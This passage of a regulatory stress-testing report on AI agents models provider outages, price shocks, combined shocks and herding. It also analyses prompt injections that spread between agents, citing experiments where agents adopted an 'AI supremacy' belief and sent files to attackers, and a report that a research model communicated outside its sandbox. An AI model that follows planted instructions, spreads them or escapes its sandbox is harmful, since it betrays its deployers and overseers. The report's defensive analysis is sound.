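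The company received far more text-generation requests that morning than on any previous day. The computers that route requests ran out of memory and began to go offline, leaving fewer to carry the traffic, until the service could no longer recover by itself. Engineers limited incoming traffic, restarted the whole routing service, then slowly let the traffic back in.

Record demand was only part of the cause. OpenAI found that its software was wasting memory on every request, and fixing this made the service three times as efficient. It also could not add routing capacity automatically, because doing so could have harmed another service. A provider can therefore have enough chips to run its models and still fail because another part of its system lacks capacity.

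The database failure of 19 July 2026, described earlier, set off a similar spiral without a rise in customer demand. OpenAI's internal caches worked less well and sent more traffic to computers that were already struggling, according to ilert's *OpenAI*.

Customers can also rush from one provider to another when neither has failed. In early 2026, Anthropic was in a public dispute with the US Defense Department, OpenAI signed a deal with the department, and some people online urged users to cancel ChatGPT. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the number of free users of Anthropic's Claude had risen by more than 60% since January, and that its paying subscribers had more than doubled since October. On 2 March, Claude's consumer apps went down amid what Anthropic called unprecedented demand.

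Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude hit by widespread service outage* (2026) puts the first notice of the outage at 11:49 and a fix at 15:25 UTC. The timing suggests that demand played a part, but Anthropic did not say that demand caused the failure. Carrier Management reported that businesses using the models in their own systems were unaffected, but according to Help Net Security, Anthropic found that some API functions were not working properly.

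Ordinary incident records offer less support for a demand scenario. Only 5 of the 156 serious Microsoft incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied produced the error code for too many requests. Refusing excess requests may not count as a serious incident, since it is how a provider is meant to protect itself. Engineers ended many of the 156 incidents by rerouting traffic or adding capacity, and neither would be easy if every provider were at capacity.

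### When provider A's customers switch

In the invented ecosystem, provider A fails while carrying 50 units of load, and the deployers behind 30 of those units switch to B and C. B and C normally carry 50 units between them and have 20% spare capacity, so they can carry 60. They take 10 of the 30 units and refuse the other 20.

If the deployers' software retries each refused request twice, the 20 refused units become 60 units of attempts. With the 60 units that B and C serve, the attempted load is 120, twice their capacity.

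Of the 500 deployers that use A, 300 have a backup provider, but only 100 of those can use it. The other 200 lose service, as do the 200 with no backup, for a total of 400. A regulator that assumed every backup would work would have expected 200 deployers to lose service.

The assumed 20% spare capacity may be too high, since Anthropic has said that demand exceeds its supply. With no spare capacity, B and C would refuse all 30 units, and attempted load would be 140 against a capacity of 50.

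How much the retries matter depends on how B and C handle them. A provider does very little work to refuse a request immediately, so it could receive 120 units of attempts and still serve 60. If B and C queue requests instead, they start working on some after the software that sent them has stopped waiting.

Even before retries, the 80 units of demand exceed capacity by a third, so each minute adds 20 seconds of work to the backlog. After six minutes, a new request waits two minutes, the limit in Zhang and Wang's experiments. Deployers willing to wait ten minutes would reach their limit after half an hour. Both times are far shorter than the seven-hour outage proposed earlier.

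From then on, B and C could stay overloaded even after A recovered and its customers left. Their own 50 units, tried three times each, would produce 150 units of attempts against a capacity of 60. To recover, they would have to cut first attempts to below 20 units, temporarily turning away more than 60% of their normal demand, and then readmit it slowly. Once A's customers had left, limiting retries to 10% of first attempts would also work, because total attempts would be 55 units, within the capacity of 60. Without such controls, a fault at A could stop the agents of all 1,000 deployers.

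The share of refunds that finish also depends on whose requests B and C refuse. If they refuse newcomers, their regular customers are unaffected and 75% of the refunds that deployers send them go through. If they refuse calls at random, every 12-call refund is at risk. When each call gets three tries and a refund stops once any call fails three times, only about 57% of refunds finish. B and C do the same amount of work in both cases, but under random refusal they spend nearly a quarter of it on refunds that later stop.

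### Levels for price and load

The regulator should set the load by counting only first attempts. Retries depend on how deployers have written their software, so they should be counted as part of the test's result. In a system-wide exercise, the regulator could also remove provider A and add up the demand that its customers say they would move to each other provider. In a test of one firm, the regulator needs to state the level of load.

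| Shock | Level | Duration or notice | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load on B and C | 1.5 times normal | 10 minutes | Busy periods in real traffic |
| Load on B and C | 1.6 times normal | 7 hours | The failover calculation and the length of past outages |
| Load on B and C | 2 times normal | 24 hours | Every customer of A switches |
| Price | 1.6 times | 30 days' notice | The rise in chip rents |
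| Price | 5 times | 30 days' notice | Reversal of OpenAI's 2026 price cut |
| Price, flat-rate plans only | Up to 70 times | No notice | The gap between subscription and per-call prices |

The lowest load is based on two sets of Alibaba traffic records, in which Lu and colleagues found that traffic in the busiest ten minutes was 16–49% above the average for the hour. A provider should handle this easily, so this level mainly tests deployers whose own rate limits leave no margin. The middle level is the example's 80 units divided by the usual 50. Its weakest assumption is the share of A's customers that switch, which the regulator would have to replace with real answers. The highest level is the most that A's failure could produce if demand otherwise stayed normal. It would suit an exploratory exercise, since many deployers have no second provider to switch to.

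The regulator has to decide whether one provider raises its price or all do. If only A does, the retailer can switch to another provider, and the scenario resembles a withdrawal with notice. A shortage of chips or power would raise prices at A, B and C together, so switching would not avoid the increase.

The evidence for a fivefold rise is indirect. Customers were paying OpenAI's old price until July 2026, so a return to it is conceivable, but no provider has raised a price that much. The closest case is the replacement for Microsoft's Bing search interfaces, which costs up to 5.8 times the old price. The regulator could defend a 1.6-fold rise in an ordinary test and should keep the fivefold rise for exploratory tests. A 70-fold rise would affect so few deployers that the regulator could handle it by asking firms whether any important agent runs on a flat-rate plan.

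### Whether a price rise is the market working

An economist might object that price rises of any size don't belong in a stress test. When capacity is short, a higher price leads people with the least urgent work to wait. A marketing agency postpones its drafts, which frees capacity for a hospital, and the prospect of profit encourages providers to build more. Refusing requests at random would neither put urgent work first nor encourage building. Prices have also fallen steeply, so a regulator that made firms prepare for a spike would be making them pay for protection against a rise when prices have been going down.

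The objection is persuasive for gradual rises. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies reconsidering their AI spending as the bills arrived, which is how a market is supposed to respond. A firm that uses fewer agents because they are too expensive has made a business decision, and even a thousand firms doing so in the same year would not mean that anything had failed.

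The case for rationing by price is weaker for services that people cannot postpone, because the customers who can pay the most are not always those with the most urgent need. A trading firm could absorb a fivefold price rise for a month. A hospital with a fixed budget and the same cap as the retailer, 1.5 times its normal monthly spending, would have to stop its agents after nine days, even though it would still have referrals to sort.

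Prices also move too slowly to prevent an overload. In the example, the backlog at B and C would reach its limit in six minutes, but providers take weeks to change their price lists. In the meantime, B and C would ration service by making customers wait or turning them away. If they fell into a metastable failure, they would serve almost nobody, whatever customers were willing to pay.

The regulator can therefore limit the price scenario to essential services and apply the demand scenario to all deployers. The demand scenario may also suggest a fairly cheap remedy. If hospitals and other essential services account for 5 of the 30 units that switch, B and C can serve all of them from their 10 spare units, provided B and C have agreed in advance to admit those customers first.

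## Malicious inputs that spread between agents

Agents read a lot of text that their deployers did not write, such as customers' emails, web pages, shared documents and messages from other agents. An attacker can put instructions in that text. If an agent follows the instructions and copies them into something it writes, the next agent that reads them may do the same. In this scenario, a malicious text reaches a few agents and spreads to many others, although every model, cloud and tool is working normally.

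### How text can attack an agent

A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single sequence of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the two. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as a third party misleading a model by inserting malicious instructions into the conversation, and compares it to phishing emails.

The retailer's refund agent has to read whatever customers send, and some customers will try to mislead it. OpenAI argues that the deployer of a similar agent, which can hand out refunds and gift cards, should expect people to deceive the agent and should limit what it can do. OpenAI warns that without such limits, a misled agent could forward private emails, send money or delete files.

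Most prompt injections go no further than the agent that reads them. To spread, the instructions must end up in that agent's emails, files, code or stored notes, and another agent must then read and follow them. The second agent may be easier to mislead than the first. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) describes agents carrying out commands from other agents in the same organisation, though they might have rejected the same commands from an outsider. Stored notes can also delay an attack, so an instruction saved on Monday can turn up in an unrelated report on Friday.

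### A common shock that starts at one point

The spread of malicious inputs between agents is, strictly, contagion, because cutting the link between two firms would protect the second. It becomes a common shock when many agents share a weakness. A malicious text stops spreading when it meets agents that ignore it, so it can reach much of the ecosystem only if many agents respond to the same words in the same way. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this "monoculture collapse" and expect it among agents built on similar models. Their paper covers agents within one organisation, but separate firms that buy the same model are in a similar position.

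Suppose the malicious text works only on provider A's model, and each compromised agent would compromise two others if every agent used that model. Half the agents in the invented ecosystem use A, so each compromised agent would compromise only one other on average, which could be enough to prevent a large outbreak.

### The branching ratio

The branching ratio is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. In Theorem 2.7, Nagaraj and Lee derive it from the average number of links each agent has to other agents, c, and the chance that the attack passes along any one link, q:

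b = c × q

If each agent has 20 links and the chance of transmission is 10%, b is 2.

When b is below 1, the outbreak dies out. One compromised agent leads to b others, those lead to b² more, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − b). With b = 0.8, that is five agents on average, however large the ecosystem is. At exactly 1, outbreaks can be bigger but still reach only a vanishing share of a large population. Above 1, an outbreak may die out early by luck, but if it takes hold it reaches a share S of the population, where

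S = 1 − exp(−b × S)

Here exp(−b × S) is the chance that an agent escapes when a share S of the population has been compromised. In the equation, every agent that does not escape is part of the outbreak.

If b is 1.5, S is 58%, and if b is 2, S is 80%. S is also the chance that an attack with one starting point takes hold, so with b = 1.5 about four attacks in ten fail to do so. Small changes in b near the threshold have large effects. An attack with b = 0.9 compromises ten agents on average, while one with b = 1.2 can reach 31% of the population.

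Segmentation divides agents into groups that cannot reach one another. With b = 2 and ten sealed segments of equal size, an outbreak from a single starting point can reach 80% of one segment, or 8% of the population. If each deployer in the invented ecosystem runs one agent, that is 80 agents instead of 800. This assumes every agent still has 20 links, all inside its own segment. If sealing the segments instead removed nine-tenths of each agent's links, b would fall to 0.2 and the attack would hardly spread.

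Segments may also be less separate than they appear. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

### An attacker with many starting points

The 8% limit applies only to an outbreak that starts in one place. Nagaraj and Lee note that if an attacker gets into several segments at once, the total reach is the sum of the outbreaks in those segments. With one starting point in each of the ten segments, a fifth of the attacks would fail to take hold and the expected reach would be 63% of the population. With three starting points in each, the expected reach would be 79%, almost as much as without segments.

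Sending a malicious text to a thousand agents takes little more effort than sending it to one. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler imagines an attacker who spends months collecting email addresses and other entry points, then waits until most of the recipients have AI reading their messages. This is a commentator's speculation, but spammers already collect addresses in bulk.

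With enough starting points, an attack can do serious damage even when b is below 1. If a share g of the agents reads the malicious text directly, the total share reached, x, solves an equation that Nagaraj and Lee use in Corollary 2.22:

x = 1 − (1 − g) × exp(−b × x)

With b = 0.8, an attack on one agent compromises five on average. An attack on 100 of the 1,000 agents compromises about 280.

### Persuasion as a second channel

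Nagaraj and Lee distinguish two ways for a compromise to travel. Along a technical link, the attack exploits something like a shared password or tool. Along the other kind, a compromised agent simply sends a request with a plausible reason, and the receiving agent carries it out with its own legitimate permissions. Suppose each agent can address c′ others and each accepts with probability p. In Theorem 2.21, the two channels add up:

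b = c × q + c′ × p

A firm that audited only its technical links might find a ratio of 0.8 and conclude that any outbreak would die out. If persuasion added 0.4, the true ratio would be 1.2 and an outbreak could reach 31% of the agents.

The sum is correct only if a persuaded agent can spread the attack through both channels. If it can pass on only the persuasion, a large outbreak requires one of the two terms to exceed 1 by itself, so values of 0.8 and 0.4 would not lead to one. Nagaraj and Lee think the first assumption usually fits shared workspaces, where the harmful action is often writing something other agents will read.

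Segmentation has to cover both channels. If a firm blocks spread through its technical links but its agents can still message anyone, and persuasion alone has a ratio of 1.5, an outbreak can reach at least 58% of the population however many technical segments there are. Separate networks and better passwords do not make an agent harder to persuade. Deployers can instead restrict which agents may write to which, label where each piece of text came from, and ensure that a request from another agent never carries the deployer's authority.

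### Experiments

In 2024 Lee and Tiwari showed that self-copying prompts could pass between connected models, and Cohen, Bitton and Nassi later published a version that spread through email assistants. Experiments from 2026 used newer models and give a better idea of how far these prompts spread.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, had six coding agents work on a shared project and gave one of them a belief to spread, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over people. They counted an agent as compromised if its final memory file clearly promoted the belief. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones. Adoption was also low when the first agent could contact only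 one other, which then had to pass the belief on.

The same researchers tested chains of agents that met briefly and kept only their stored files. Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026) reports that all four of the action-based instructions they tried survived 20 hand-offs. One type of stored file carried 88% of the attempts to pass an instruction on, and 55% of those attempts succeeded. Other files carried the remaining 12%, of which about 17% succeeded. About half of all attempts succeeded, so a compromised agent would have to make about two for b to reach 1.

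GPT-5.4 resisted AI supremacy in the coding test but was as vulnerable as Haiku 4.5 in the chains, so a model that is safe in one setting may not be safe in another. A one-paragraph warning in the standing instructions almost stopped the spread. The researchers tried more than 150 variants against Haiku 4.5 with this warning, and none compromised more than one agent in a chain. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

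*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an experiment that more closely resembles how separate firms' agents interact. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not message one another, so text passed between them only when people shared documents. The researchers planted one malicious document in each of 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, and three in each of three groups of 30. They counted an assistant as compromised if it stored the attacker's goal in its memory.

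| Model | Compromised in small groups | Compromised in groups of 30 | Early branching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% | 1.6 |

The last two columns come from only three runs per model, and a single assistant that compromised 19 others inflates the ratio for Kimi-K2.6. The assistants' software also didn't check what they stored and, by default, didn't check which public sites they contacted. The researchers found that an ordinary classifier could have flagged every compromised memory from their main attack, though it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

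For two of the models, the attack spread further than the formula for many starting points predicts. With a tenth of the assistants exposed at the start and a ratio of 1.6, the formula predicts that the attack will reach about 70% of all assistants, but it reached at least 90% in the experiment. One likely reason is that the formula gives each link only one chance to transmit the attack, whereas a malicious document stays in circulation. In runs that lasted 51–55 time steps, one document was still compromising new readers 41 steps after an assistant wrote it.

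### Demonstrations and attacks in use

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had discovered self-copying prompt injections in simulated environments. Agents copied the instructions into their own emails and files, but OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (DoNews, 2026) adds that the tests involved weaker models and that there were no known real-world cases.

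Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy them into new documents, which could then spread them in the same way. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March and tried twice to fix it, but Måløy published the findings after 144 days with no fix in place.

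In October, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* reported that Syed Anas Mohiuddin had shown malicious instructions passing from agent to agent on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the US federal government and others. Google has fixed its flaw, which was rated 8 out of 10 for severity. These attacks travelled along a chain of agents that trusted one another, a much more limited spread than an outbreak.

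There is less evidence of real-world attacks. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The count shows that someone is posting prompt injections where agents will read them, but not that any of them spread. None of these cases is an outbreak among working agents at many organisations.

Conventional software has had such outbreaks. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw in Windows to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days, even though Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. It disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts. WannaCry shows that an attack on a shared weakness can spread across thousands of organisations before they repair it. It is weaker evidence about agents, because a worm copies itself exactly while a model may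 reword or drop an instruction. In the document-sharing experiment, compromised assistants reproduced the attacker's goal in 69% of what they wrote.

### Levels by ratio, starting points and containment

The figures below come from applying the formula one step at a time to the 1,000 agents of the invented ecosystem, assuming each hand-off takes an hour. Containment occurs when providers block the text or deployers disconnect the affected agents.

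| | Limited spread | Fast spread | Coordinated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching ratio | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Starting points | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Time to containment | 24 hours | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| Agents compromised | 45 | 370 | 830 |
| Agents compromised if containment takes 3 hours | 30 | 75 | 650 |
| Main support | Direct attacks that spread a little | Ratios in the document-sharing experiment | An attacker with a prepared list |

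Eight hours allows for an attack that begins just after staff go home. Three hours is about the best a regulator could expect. DoNews reports that OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes that a research model was communicating outside its sandbox, a sealed test environment, and that the run ended in under three hours. OpenAI was watching its own system, whereas hundreds of deployers would first have to realise they had the same problem.

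The time each hand-off takes matters as much as the time to containment. If agents pass text on only when people exchange documents, a hand-off might take a day, and the fast outbreak would take three days to compromise 75 agents.

The branching ratio depends partly on deployers' defences, so the regulator should set it for agents with no special defences and count the effect of any defences in the test results. If half the agents ignored the text, a ratio of 2 would fall to 1 and the outbreak could not take hold. With a ratio of 1.5, protecting a third of the agents would be enough.

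The regulator also has to specify what compromised agents do. Leaking documents is a reasonable choice, since at least 96% of the compromised assistants in the document-sharing experiment sent files to the attacker. The scenario should also include a second wave, because clearing an agent's memory does not remove the documents it has already written, and the next document it reads may compromise it again. Some deployers would probably switch off healthy agents because they could not tell which were safe, and the test should count those losses too.

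### Demonstrated attacks without an outbreak

The scenario is worth testing because researchers have demonstrated nearly every part of it, some of them on products that people use, and no complete defence is in sight. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports OpenAI's view that prompt injection may never be fully "solved".

The case against this scenario is that no large outbreak has happened and models are improving quickly. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it tried against GPT-5.1, but in only 0.05% of its direct attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differed, so the fall does not measure progress exactly. If 0.05% were the chance of transmission per link, each agent would need 2,000 links for b to reach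 1.

But a regulator should not rely on that figure. In the sharing experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family, adopted the attacker's goal in 69% of cases when it read a malicious document. The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to reach that rate. They abandoned a similar attempt on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of the attacks were reaching a second assistant. Better models seem to make spreading attacks more expensive, which would deter petty criminals more than hostile states.

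The absence of outbreaks is also weak evidence that they are unlikely. Few agents have had broad autonomy, and attackers may be waiting until there are more of them. The regulator could justify using the limited level in an ordinary test, because it assumes only ten successful attacks and a little onward spread. The other two levels belong in exploratory exercises until there is evidence of an attack spreading between organisations.

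### Whether simulations exaggerate the spread

The simulated agents may be too densely connected and too alike to represent real ones. The density is less of a problem than it first appears, because b depends on an agent's number of contacts, not on their share of the population. In the groups of 30, each assistant shared documents with three to nine others, and about a fifth of all possible pairs were connected. No real agent exchanges documents with a fifth of an economy, but a retailer's agent may write to thousands of customers, some of whom have agents reading their email.

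Agents also have to be in frequent contact for an outbreak to spread quickly. Outbreaks in the larger groups grew by only about one assistant every two time steps, because an uninfected assistant often read nothing malicious. Nobody has measured how often real agents read one another's work, so the regulator would have to ask the companies that run email and document services for this data.

The stronger concern is that every assistant in a run used the same model, and the researchers developed a separate attack for each model. If an attack worked only on provider A's model and agents met at random, A's 50% share would halve the ratio. The figures of 1.3 and 1.6 would fall to 0.65 and 0.8, below the threshold, and only the inflated 2.1 would remain above it, at 1.05. Nagaraj and Lee suspect that a persuasive request carries over between models better than a software exploit does, but the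 experiment did not test this.

Links in real networks are also less evenly distributed than in the random network of Theorem 2.7, which can make an outbreak easier to start. Suppose 900 agents have 2 links each, 100 hubs have 20 each, and the chance of transmission is 20%. Because links lead disproportionately to hubs, the agent at the end of a random link has 11.5 links on average. Of these, 10.5 lead onward, so the true ratio is 2.1 and the attack can spread. The simple formula instead uses the average over all agents, 3.8 links, and gives b = 0.76, which would mean that the attack dies out.

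The same unevenness would limit the outbreak to about 26% of these agents, compared with 82% in an even network with the same ratio, because most agents have only two links through which the attack can arrive. Transmission was also uneven in the groups of 30, where the most prolific fifth of compromised assistants caused 69% of transmissions. Protecting only the 100 hubs would stop the outbreak in this example, so a regulator should first identify the agents whose work is read by the most other agents.

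## Combined shocks and gaps in the set

The five shocks can cause one another. An outage at provider A can overload providers B and C, and a compromised update can lead a government to order a model's withdrawal. A regulator that tested each shock only by itself would miss these combinations, and might also miss events outside the five types.

### Two chains of events

In the failover calculation, A's failure sends 30 units of load to rivals that have room for 10, so an outage causes a surge in demand within minutes. A price rise is less certain to follow, because providers take weeks to change their price lists and an ordinary outage would be over by then. Prices would be more likely to rise if A stayed down for days and its customers signed contracts with B and C. Some deployers would immediately pay more, though, because the discount they had negotiated with A would not apply at B.

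The other chain begins when an attacker corrupts an update to A's model. Suppose A discovers this after three days, and the government orders it to withdraw the model until outside experts have checked it. Such a reaction is believable because the US government issued its June 2026 order over a flaw that other models shared. A might avoid an order by returning to an older version, but officials would want to know that the attacker had not altered that version too.

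Both events need the same staff, and the retailer could count on them twice if it tested the events separately. If 3% of its refunds went wrong for three days, staff would have to check all 30,000 refunds from those days to find the bad ones. Suppose they can check or process 2,000 refunds a day, so the check takes 15 days. If A also withdraws the model, the same staff have to process 10,000 new refunds a day by hand until the retailer moves the agent to another of A's models, which takes ten days. By then 80,000 refunds are waiting, and nobody has begun to look for the bad payments, which become harder to recover with time.

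### Joint plausibility

Suppose that in a given year an outage at A has a probability of 0.02 and an overload at B and C has a probability of 0.05. If the events were independent, the probability of both would be 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, and a critic could fairly call the combination far-fetched. But if an outage at A raises the probability of an overload to 0.5, the probability of both is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, ten times as high.

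The regulator therefore has to defend the 0.5, which it can do even if the two events have never happened together. For the overload, it can ask deployers where they would send their work and ask B and C how much they could accept. The evidence for the other chain is thinner, consisting mainly of one government's behaviour in one month. The argument still holds if the estimate is somewhat wrong. If the true figure were 0.2, the pair would have a probability of 0.004, still four times the figure for independent events.

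Two events can also coincide because they share a cause. A heatwave might damage one provider's data centre and force another to cut its power use on the same afternoon.

Attackers can also link shocks, because they can choose when to act. In the teaching slides *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Danielsson (2026) uses "double coincidence" for a shock that hits a system already under stress. An attack that would be a costly nuisance on a calm day could have deepened the crisis on 1 October 2008, soon after the bank Lehman Brothers failed. Officials and banks' crisis teams would already have been busy, and people might have taken a bank's late payment as a sign of insolvency.

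If markets are under severe stress on 5% of days, an accident has a 5% chance of falling on one of them. An attacker who watches funding costs and volatility can wait for such a day. If an accident and an attack each have an annual probability of 0.02, the probability of coinciding with stress is 0.001 for the accident and approaches 0.02 for an attack by someone patient. Danielsson adds that a hostile state could create the stress itself, for example by spreading a false report that a bank is failing. An attacker who wanted to stop agents would find the timing even easier, because providers announce their outages on public status pages, and the attacker could hit provider A on a day when provider B was already down.

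Regulators already make qualitative judgements of this kind. According to Sky News' *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (2026), the Bank of England concluded in July that several vulnerabilities had become more likely to materialise at the same time and amplify one another.

### Stacking too many events

A chain of shocks becomes less likely with each step added, even when each step follows from the one before. In one such chain, A fails, B and C become overloaded, deployers rush to install a library that connects them to other models, the library turns out to be malicious, and a government orders everyone to stop using it. If A's failure has a probability of 0.02 and each later step has a probability of 0.5 once the previous one has happened, the whole chain has a probability of 0.02 × 0.5⁴ = 0.00125, or one in 800. If each later step has a probability of 0.2, the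 figure is about one in 31,000.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely even as it makes it less likely. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people thought a flood drowning more than 1,000 Americans was more probable following a Californian earthquake than from any cause at all. The people who write and review a scenario can make the same mistake, especially if they have spent months working out how each event leads to the next.

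Long chains also make the results hard to interpret. If most deployers fail after five events, the regulator cannot tell which event caused the failure or which precaution would have prevented it. It would do better to test the first event alone and then add the second. In the failover example, A's outage stops 200 deployers if B and C have enough spare capacity and 400 if they do not, so the overload accounts for the additional 200. A third event belongs in the scenario only if separate evidence supports the link and the event changes what deployers would have to do.

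### Scenarios that others have proposed

*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026), a paper for the Spanish research foundation Funcas, sets out four scenarios for banks and links them to past events.

| Scenario | Main benchmark | Assumed size |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven cyberattack on a major global bank | Past breaches and ransomware attacks, and CrowdStrike | 8–24 hours of disruption, with direct losses of $1–2 billion or more |
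| Run on a bank's deposits | Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), 2023 | Customers withdraw 25–40% of deposits in 12 hours |
| Trading systems sell together | The 2010 flash crash and the August 2024 carry trade unwind | Share indices fall 10–12% in a day |
| Outage at an AI or cloud provider | CrowdStrike, 2024 | 12–48 hours |

The benchmarks are real, severe events. SVB lost $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day, and customers had asked to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. In the flash crash, the Dow Jones share index fell about 9% in 36 minutes. In August 2024, investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy other assets rushed to sell them, and Japan's TOPIX index fell 12% in a day.

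A stress test could not use all four scenarios as written. The deposit run and the market fall specify how much damage occurs, which a test is supposed to find out. For the run, the regulator would instead specify the false reports and how many people saw them. The provider outage has a clear length but no clear cause. Rodríguez Fernández allows for a bad update, an attack or poisoned training data, and deployers would notice some of these much sooner than others. The outage's upper limit of 48 hours is also about three times the length of the longest provider outage described earlier.

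In the deposit run scenario, fake videos and posts deceive people instead of agents, which none of the five shocks covers. A false report that the retailer was about to collapse could similarly lead thousands of customers to ask for refunds on the same evening. The retailer might then run out of cash even though its agents and suppliers were all working.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, April 2026) proposes a Macroprudential AI Stress Test, a test of the financial system as a whole. A financial authority would give many AI investors the same badly wrong signal, measure how similar their models are, and trace how their trades affect later predictions. Firms whose models were highly correlated would have to hold more capital.

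The proposal rests on a model in which AI investors share some of their errors and learn from prices that their own trades have moved. The combined effect of these links is a number r, and losses in extreme events grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − r)

This has the same form as the multiplier for agents that respond to one another. Meng and Chen use American investment managers' filings and other market data to estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18–54% larger. The filings are quarterly, so they cannot show whether AI investors rush to sell on the same afternoon. Meng and Chen acknowledge that their estimate of the feedback from prices may include ordinary learning.

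The five shocks don't include a wrong signal like theirs, but a regulator could easily add one. A shared data service might send false information by accident, with no malicious text and no spread between agents. If a popular parcel-tracking service marked every delivery as lost, the agents of hundreds of retailers would start paying refunds. This is a common shock by the earlier definition, and the regulator could set its levels much as it would for a faulty update. Feedback is harder to add because agents' mistakes may take months to appear in the data that later models learn from.

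Insurers approach the problem through accumulation risk, the danger that one event leads many policyholders to claim at once. Trout and colleagues call for formal catastrophe scenarios that include single points of failure, concentrated supply chains and failures that emerge from the interaction of many agents. They suggest that bodies such as the Prudential Regulation Authority and Lloyd's of London commission the modelling. Their proposal is mostly a plan for developing scenarios, so it does not yet give regulators a set they can use.

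The insurers' work is most useful for understanding what happens after a shock. Most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under ordinary policies whose wording and premiums don't account for it. After a large loss, insurers might all exclude agents from their policies in the same month. Trout and colleagues compare this to the period after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when the loss of terrorism cover halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. They estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused a slowdown and insurers withdrew. A hospital with a working model and a tested backup might still have to switch off its agents because it could not insure them.

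A provider could also run out of money. The Bank of England's current system-wide exercise assumes a fall in AI valuations. If such a fall bankrupted provider A, its customers would face something close to a permanent withdrawal, and B and C might struggle to raise money for new capacity just as those customers arrived.

### Trading agents that sell together

The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to learn whether trading agents cause herding and how to limit it, according to *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (The Business Times). Options include market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a crash. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of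 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, explain why fast traders can make a market more fragile. Each investor chooses to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis, while running pays nothing. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run reaches the market's resilience. In the model, a run occurs whenever resilience is below

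(c / b) × [(1 − m) × p + m]

Here m is the share of investors that are AI systems, and p is the chance that a human who tries to run gets out in time. AI systems always do. Suppose c / b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. With human investors only, the threshold is 0.3. If half the investors are AI systems, it rises to 0.4. A market that would fail only if 35% of investors ran is safe with human investors but not with the mixture, even though its finances are the same.

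More accurate information does not change this threshold, but it makes investors' behaviour closer to all or nothing, because fewer of them misjudge which side of the threshold the market is on. AI can also calm a market. Danielsson notes that a system that classifies a shock as mild will stay in the market and may even buy.

The model assumes that AI systems are rational investors, which real language models may not be. In Hansen and Lee's herding experiment, models mostly relied on their own information. But Nagaraj and Lee report that when the researchers reversed the usual colours, showing good news in red and bad news in green, about a quarter of the agents' decisions became plain errors, such as buying on bad news. A data service that changed its display might therefore mislead many agents at once, even if every number remained accurate.

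The five shocks deliberately exclude herding, because agents that all react sensibly to accurate news have not suffered a common shock. A regulator should still include it as a response to the shocks. A's customers already herd when they all switch to B and C. Outside finance, retailers' agents might all read an accurate report of delays at one courier, move their parcels to rival couriers and overwhelm those couriers.

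The regulator should also test any safeguards. In Meng and Chen's simulation, a rule that slowed trading made extreme losses worse, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them. For now, investors mostly use AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks* reports that Breeden's most immediate concern about AI was its growing cyber ability. Herding suits an exploratory exercise, and attaching penalties to the results would be premature.

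### Triggers and underlying weaknesses

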